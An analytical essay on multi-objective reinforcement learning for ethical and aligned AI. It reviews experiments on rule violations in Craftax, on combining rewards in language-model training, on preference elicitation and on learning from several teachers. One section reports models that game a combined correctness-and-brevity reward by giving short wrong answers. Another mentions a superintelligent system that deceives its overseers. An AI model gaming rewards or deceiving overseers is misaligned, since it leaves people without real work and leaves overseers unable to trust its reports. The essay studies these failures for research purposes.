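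The steadier action is sometimes the less safe one. If a patient will die with any result below 2.0, only the gamble offers a chance of survival. Having the agent learn the whole distribution of outcomes, as Mannion and colleagues suggest, would help an operator who wants to change the acceptable level of risk later. An agent whose utility function is fixed in advance can use expected utility alone.

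### An experiment on bad episodes

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether applying the utility function to each episode makes a practical difference. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and develops technology, and added three dilemmas in which breaking a rule was meant to earn more points:

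- No Killing: the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, although they are easy food. It can farm instead.
- Sustainability: the agent must not harvest more than eight units of wood in an episode.
- Proportional Force: the agent must not kill hostile creatures that are more than five tiles away.

The experiment compared four training methods. One subtracted 10 points for each violation and, in some versions, ended the episode after the first or fourth. A weight sweep tried five linear weights on violations. A Lagrangian constraint set a limit on the average number of violations and adjusted the penalty to meet it. The ESR method gave the agent almost full credit for its points while the episode stayed within a limit on violations and almost none once it went over, with a further penalty for each violation.

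The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting. Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in the same environment, which counted every violation and never ended an episode early.

The four methods were indistinguishable when compared on averages. An agent with no ethical training scored 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of its No Killing episodes. Getting violations close to zero lowered the score by about five or six points with every method. The researchers had expected the methods to perform alike, since some linear weighting can reach any point on the frontier between average score and average violations.

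The differences appeared in the worst episodes. These are the No Killing results for three agents with similar scores:

| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, budget of one kill | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weight sweep, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

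The comparison seems unfavorable to the weight sweep, although Singh and colleagues consider it, if anything, generous because the weight-sweep agent has a higher score. That agent earned its extra point partly by killing more, with about 1.8 times as many violations per step as the ESR agent. A more heavily weighted agent scored 32.9 and averaged only 1.18 kills in its worst tenth. The Lagrangian agent is a better comparison because its score and violation rate nearly match those of the ESR agent, and ESR has a real but small advantage over it.

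The gap was much larger on Sustainability. The ESR agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent, and had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55%. But Singh and colleagues regard Sustainability as a weaker test, because the penalty per violation gave the ESR agent little reason to use its budget, and one training run collapsed. Proportional Force tested very little, since even the agent with no ethical training hardly ever attacked from a distance.

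An agent can also keep to its budget without behaving well. The ESR agent killed at least one creature in about half of its No Killing episodes (the paper gives both 48% and 56%), because its utility function allowed one kill. A stricter version killed almost nothing and scored 30.9. These results come from one game, with three seeds and hand-written rules.

### Turning utility into a reward

Singh and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm that expects a single reward at each step. They made it work with ESR by setting each step's reward to the change in utility:

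rₜ = u(**R**ₜ) − u(**R**ₜ₋₁)

**R**ₜ is the vector of running totals up to step *t*, here the game score and the penalties. If u is zero at the start, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards for an episode are added up, leaving only u(**G**). Maximising the expected sum of these rewards is therefore the same as maximising ESR.

As with other threshold rules, the agent also has to see its running totals. With a budget of one kill, a second kill lowers the agent's utility by about 6 points if it has scored 5 so far, and by about 21 if it has scored 20. To check whether this extra information caused the improvement, Singh and colleagues gave the totals to an agent with linear weights. Its worst episodes hardly changed, at 1.12 violations with a score of 32.5.

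This device addresses a complaint about scalar rewards in the 2022 reply to Silver and his co-authors, that a non-linear utility leaves the agent with no reward until the episode ends. Mannion and colleagues warn that applying a non-linear function to each step's rewards can produce the wrong behaviour, and the device avoids this too by applying the function to the totals. However, the cancellation is exact only if the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones. Singh and colleagues mostly trained with a slight discount on later rewards, and estimate that this shifted scores by up to three or four points.

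The agent in this experiment learned from a scalar reward, so the result supports applying a non-linear utility function to each episode but does not show that an agent must receive an uncombined reward vector. Bowling and colleagues similarly found that adding running totals to the state can repair a violation of their fifth axiom. *It's a matter of timescale* also cites a 2023 method for converting an ESR problem into one with a scalar reward and an enlarged state. Someone still has to measure score and violations separately, and the agent sees both totals as observations rather than rewards.

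### When one reward is easier to earn

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model on several rewards. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies training that combines a reward for the main task, such as answering a maths problem correctly, with a reward for something secondary, such as keeping the answer under 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

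Adding the two rewards treats them symmetrically, which favours whichever is easier to earn. Suppose a careful solution is correct 60% of the time but always too long, while a bare guess is always short but wrong. The solution earns 0.6 on average and the guess earns 1, so training makes guesses more common. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with two yes-or-no rewards, that a broad class of symmetric rules leads to the easier behaviour wherever training starts.

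Their fix is to give credit for the secondary reward only when the model has earned the main one:

R = R_main × (1 + R_secondary) / 2

A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
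|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, added equally | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| The lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| Brevity credited only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

The failure of the 0.9 and 0.1 weights is surprising, since a correct answer earns nine times as much reward as a short one. They failed because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem and rescales the differences between their rewards. If all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because some are shorter, and the rescaling turns that small difference into a large one. When the secondary reward was for giving a negative number as the answer, the same weights worked on this model but failed on a smaller one. This supports Hayes and colleagues' complaint that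 engineers who tune weights by hand are partly guessing.

Taking the lower of the two rewards, a non-linear rule, also failed because a long correct answer earned no more than a wrong one. So a rule has to reflect the right priorities as well as being non-linear. The successful rule resembles thresholded lexicographic ordering, with correctness first and brevity second, and it also produces a single number.

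Li and colleagues choose the main reward by training the model briefly on each reward alone and taking the one that changes the model's behaviour least. This method selected correctness in every setting they tried, but they acknowledge that its choice may not match what people really want. It also assumes that one objective should take priority, which is harder to accept when safety, privacy and fairness could each reasonably come first.

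## Where the objectives and preferences come from

Whichever rule an agent uses to choose, somebody has to decide what to measure and how much each measurement matters. Mannion and colleagues think that designers of scalar rewards often do this arbitrarily. Their example is a self-driving car that hits street furniture, such as a bollard. The designer could set the reward at −10, −100 or −1,000,000, and has no good reason to prefer one over the others. Designers also tend to add such penalties to other reward terms, which makes it almost impossible for the agent to tell which part of its behaviour produced which part of the total.

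Some tasks have a natural measure, such as profit for a share-trading program. For tasks without one, Mannion and colleagues propose their event-based rewards of 1 or 0, with people deciding separately, in the utility function, how good or bad each event is.

### Does the arbitrary number disappear?

It may only have moved from the reward to the utility function. Suppose the car loses one point per minute of travel and has a choice of two routes, with invented figures:

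| Route | Minutes | Chance of a collision | Total at −10 | Total at −100 | Total at −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 0.2% | −20.02 | −20.2 | −2,020 |
| Long | 22 | 0.1% | −22.01 | −22.1 | −1,022 |

The car takes the short route with either of the smaller penalties and the long route with the largest. It switches at a penalty of 2,000, which nobody could guess from the reward. An event-based agent with linear weights behaves the same way, because its weight on collisions has the same effect as the penalty. A threshold would remove the need for a weight, but someone would have to choose a limit, such as 0.15%. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, cite the 2021 paper with approval but accept that designers must set some relative scale between objectives.

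Still, the number is now much easier to discuss. The car's operator can show a regulator the times and the risks and ask whether halving the risk is worth two minutes, which people can answer. If the answer changes, the operator changes the utility function and leaves the record of events alone. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suspected that much of multi-objective learning was ordinary learning with a more complicated objective, but saw similar gains in letting people inspect the vector and change how the agent combines its entries while it is running.

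That seems the right defence, although people can still misjudge the effect of a visible weight. In the language-model experiments on correctness and brevity, a weight of 0.9 on correctness looked safe but did not prevent very short wrong answers.

Recording events as 0 or 1 also loses information, since a scraped bollard and an injured pedestrian both count as one collision. The designer can list them as separate events, but this makes the vector longer. Mannion and colleagues suggest that software could identify events automatically, for example by tracking the mean and variance of what the agent observes and flagging large deviations. This would probably detect a crash, but it could miss routine harm, such as pollution that a plant emits at the same level every day.

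### Asking people what they prefer

Mannion and colleagues think the most promising way to obtain the utility function is preference elicitation, which means asking people to compare outcomes and inferring their utility from the answers. They consider it more direct than learning from demonstrations, which are tedious to provide and require someone skilled at the task.

The main example is a 2018 study of traffic control in Amsterdam by Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. The software estimates a person's utility for every option and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It shows the person an option that looks likely to improve on the best so far, updates its estimates from the response, and repeats. The researchers simulated 256 settings of the traffic controls during rush hour and scored each on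 11 objectives. They then removed every setting for which another was at least as good on all 11 objectives and better on at least one, which left 75.

Two experts from the city then searched for the best setting in two ways. In the pairwise version, they compared the current favourite with one new option at a time. In the ranking version, they placed each new option in an ordered list. With pairwise comparison, the two experts needed 22 and 20 queries and arrived at different settings. With ranking, they needed 8 and 12 queries and arrived at the same setting. Both preferred ranking.

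Mannion and colleagues cite this as a success for pairwise comparison, but Zintgraf and colleagues recommended ranking. A test with two people is weak evidence for either method, especially as nobody knew which setting was truly best for them. In a separate test, 50 online workers chose between job offers according to preferences the researchers had described to them, and the methods did about equally well.

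The objectives in Amsterdam were also unusually convenient because all 11 concerned delays and queue lengths, which the simulator could already measure. Mannion and colleagues write that such methods could "readily be adapted" to fairness and safety, but someone has to decide what a fairness score measures before an expert can compare two of them.

Their other two sources cover far more people and situations. The Moral Machine, an MIT survey, collected tens of millions of responses by asking people to choose between pairs of autonomous vehicle scenarios that differed in some morally sensitive feature. Mannion and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys need careful design for one specific problem and that their results may not carry over to real situations. The responses must also be combined somehow, and in their 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues warn that a single utility function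 for everybody may simply represent average preferences and neglect minority views.

The last source is stories. One research group trained a classifier on comic strips to judge how well a described action matches the main character's behaviour. Mannion and colleagues like this approach because the comics already exist, so it scales better than a survey. But a comic strip reflects the norms of its author and its time, and Mannion and colleagues themselves stress that social values depend on context and can change quickly, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

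### Learning from several people at once

The methods so far assume that the agent already has a reward for each objective and only needs to know the trade-off. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, dropped this assumption. Their agent learns a separate reward model for each of several teachers, who watch pairs of short clips of its behaviour and say which they prefer. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that a model assigns to clips A and B, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers B is:

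P(B preferred to A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The model predicts that a teacher will prefer a clip that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the teacher's answers. The agent then learns six policies, each weighting the teachers differently.

The experiments used four simulated tasks, such as making a robot run, and mostly two scripted teachers with opposing preferences, such as speed and saving energy. Training one reward model on all the teachers' answers produced almost no progress, and neither did averaging the two learned rewards. LEMUR came closest to the performance of an agent given the teachers' true rewards.

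Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. Each teacher's result is the return of the policy that suits that teacher best, so a method with six policies can satisfy two teachers with different policies, while a method with one must satisfy both with the same policy. A fairer comparison is with an earlier method that also learns six policies but pools the feedback. On a standard measure of how good and varied the policies are, LEMUR scored 3.67 million on one task and the earlier method scored 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

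Each teacher made 3,900 comparisons by default, although 260 were enough for adequate policies on the running task. In the only test with human feedback, which Adikari and colleagues describe as a proof of concept, the researchers themselves each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. The main version gives the learner each teacher's exact trade-off between the underlying quantities, which a real person could rarely supply. A version without this information still found reasonable compromises.

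Each entry in LEMUR's vector represents one teacher's overall preferences rather than an objective such as safety or cost. The method leaves the final choice to the teachers, who each pick a favourite from the six policies. This works when each person has their own robot, but people who share a set of traffic lights need a vote or a negotiation, which Vamplew and colleagues expect to be slow and subject to the known limits of voting systems.

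*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that learns from feedback how to trade off completing a task against obeying a rule of conduct. In each round, many copies of the agent choose between the two. The environment rewards one choice, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made it reproduce. If the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds, a population that always chooses the task grows until the first round that rewards conduct, and then dies out. The population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct.

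An agent that keeps count of past rewards converges to this split, but an agent with fixed linear weights does not. If the task has a positive weight, the second agent will choose it whenever it is valuable enough, even where people never reward that choice. Brennan and colleagues also found that later training on the task alone can undo what the agent has learned, and they point out that an agent learns bad trade-offs just as effectively from a badly designed environment.

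The 80–20 result depends on every copy facing the same round and on wrong choices being fatal. It is also a strange standard for trustworthiness. If people approve of breaking a rule in 80% of cases of a certain type, they would presumably want the agent to find out what is different about the other 20%, rather than break it at random 80% of the time.

### When preferences change

Mannion and colleagues propose handling changing norms with multi-policy learning, which lets an operator switch to another policy that the agent has already learned. Vamplew and colleagues describe a 2023 system that switches policies itself during use. It monitors how a person reacts to each action, and if the person seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of what the person wants and switches to a policy that fits the new estimate.

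*Scalar reward is not enough* builds this into a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent learns a set of policies, selects one and carries it out, and an overseer reviews the result after an incident or at a regular inspection. What happens next depends on what went wrong:

- If the outcome was undesirable but the agent predicted it correctly, the overseer selects another policy and nobody has to retrain the agent.
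- If the agent's estimates were wrong, or a new situation left them very uncertain, the agent needs more training.
- If the review uncovers an objective that nobody had included, the designers may have to change the system itself.

One example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The agent recognises that the parrot is an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against production. It should ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if it cannot reach one. If the parrot is flying straight at the production line, the agent has to act at once, and people review its decision afterwards.

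The cycle is sensible, and most of it would also work for a scalar agent. An engineer could train ten scalar agents with different weights and keep them all. LEMUR does something close to this, since each of its six policies maximises a weighted sum. The advantage comes from keeping the measurements separate and preparing several policies.

That preparation takes computing power. Vamplew and colleagues concede in their forum post that multi-objective learning generally needs more of it than scalar learning and that the gap widens with the number of objectives, although reusing experience may save effort when preferences change often. They add in a 2024 overview that most work considers only two to four objectives. One objective for each of the seven European requirements would exceed that, and a well-known theory of basic human values has ten. For very large models, they point to a method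 that needs less computing power, in which developers fine-tune one copy of a model per objective and then blend the copies' parameters to get the trade-off they want.

### Explaining a decision

Mannion and colleagues claim that separate estimates for each objective give an agent a "huge advantage" in explaining its actions, because a scalar agent can only report that its action had the highest expected reward. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues imagine an agent explaining that it went left because going left took only a few seconds longer than going right and halved the chance of hitting a person.

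This explanation is more useful than a single total, but it is incomplete because it could describe a fall in risk from two in a hundred to one in a hundred or from two in a million to one in a million. A good explanation would give the risks and the weight or threshold that made the extra seconds worthwhile. An agent with a vector reward could supply both. But a designer could also add separate predictions of travel time and collision risk to an agent that learns from a scalar reward, so the explanation depends more on having those predictions than on the form of the reward.

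Mannion and colleagues left tests of such explanations to future work. More detail may not make an agent easier to understand. Smith and colleagues note that the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and they are not sure that the approach makes behaviour easier to predict.

The claim also assumes that the reported values are accurate. When Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR's learned rewards with the true ones, the rank correlation was 0.945 on one task but only 0.52 on a task in which a robot arm closes a drawer. An explanation based on the rewards learned for the drawer task could be quite wrong without any dishonesty. *Scalar reward is not enough* acknowledges the more worrying case, in which a superintelligent system is motivated to deceive its overseers or reasons in ways too complex for people to follow. The paper argues that attempting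 oversight is still better than not attempting it, and that a multi-objective system would be more transparent than a scalar one. The claim about transparency is plausible for a program that prints its own value table, but much less plausible for a system that composes its own explanations.

### Objectives that nobody listed

A reader of the forum post wrote that people have a lot of information about human values that they would like to give an AI system, but asked why multi-objective learning was particularly interesting and whether splitting a reward into several channels led to anything that was not already obvious. Vamplew replied that influential researchers were advocating scalar rewards as a path to general AI, and that a scalar covering everything that matters is hard to specify and inflexible. He added that a reward vector can include information from other sources. For example,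 designers could write an ethical system as a set of rules and use its output as one entry, or include several ethical systems and let the agent look for a compromise when they conflict.

This explains how an agent can use values that people have already written down, but it does not help with the ones they forgot. Suppose the power plant controller tracks fuel cost, emissions, noise and safety, and nobody thought of the river that cools the plant. If heating the river saves even a little fuel, the controller will heat it as far as emissions, noise and safety allow. Smith and colleagues argue that each objective guards against excessive pursuit of the others, provided that designers identify all the fundamental objectives they care about. Vamplew and colleagues similarly require that, to serve a diverse group, the objectives cover everything any stakeholder considers relevant.

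Adding an objective later, such as the river, may also be difficult. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) wrote in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* that they knew of no studies of reward vectors that can grow. So the review-and-adjust cycle is much better at changing weights than at adding newly discovered objectives.

One partial remedy is a low-impact objective, which penalises the agent for any change its task does not require. Smith and colleagues describe multi-objective learning as an extension of this idea. A controller with this objective would have some incentive to leave the river alone even if nobody had mentioned it. But the designer has to define impact, for instance as irreversible change or as departure from what would have happened anyway, and a poor definition could fail to cover damage to the river or could penalise harmless changes.

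Another remedy, suggested in the 2018 article on human-aligned AI, is to give the agent several independently written utility functions and discard outliers. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley later planned a test of a similar idea in *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, a funding application on the site Manifund. Several practitioners would each write a reward for the same task, and the agent would treat these rewards as the entries of a vector. The researchers would compare this agent with agents trained on each reward alone, using a true measure of performance that none of the agents had seen. The plan borrows from NASA's work in the late 1980s, in which separate teams wrote the same software so that disagreements between versions would reveal mistakes.

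Here is how it might work for a delivery robot, with invented scores from three designers:

| Behaviour | Designer 1 | Designer 2 | Designer 3 | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver by road | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 8 | 7 |
| Drive in circles | 30 | 0 | 1 | 10.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliver across a garden | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Designer 1 accidentally rewarded distance travelled, so a robot that maximises the mean score drives in circles. Maximising the median or the lowest score instead prevents this. But all three designers forgot that people mind having their flowers crushed, so a robot that uses either of these still drives across the garden.

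In their application, the researchers name strongly correlated errors as one of two main ways the project could fail. They think such errors are very unlikely, based on a 2023 analysis of human-written rewards. That may be true of slips such as Designer 1's, but it is harder to believe of omissions, because designers with similar training tend to overlook similar things. The researchers also hope to use rewards written by language models, where shared omissions seem even more likely, especially if one model writes all the rewards.
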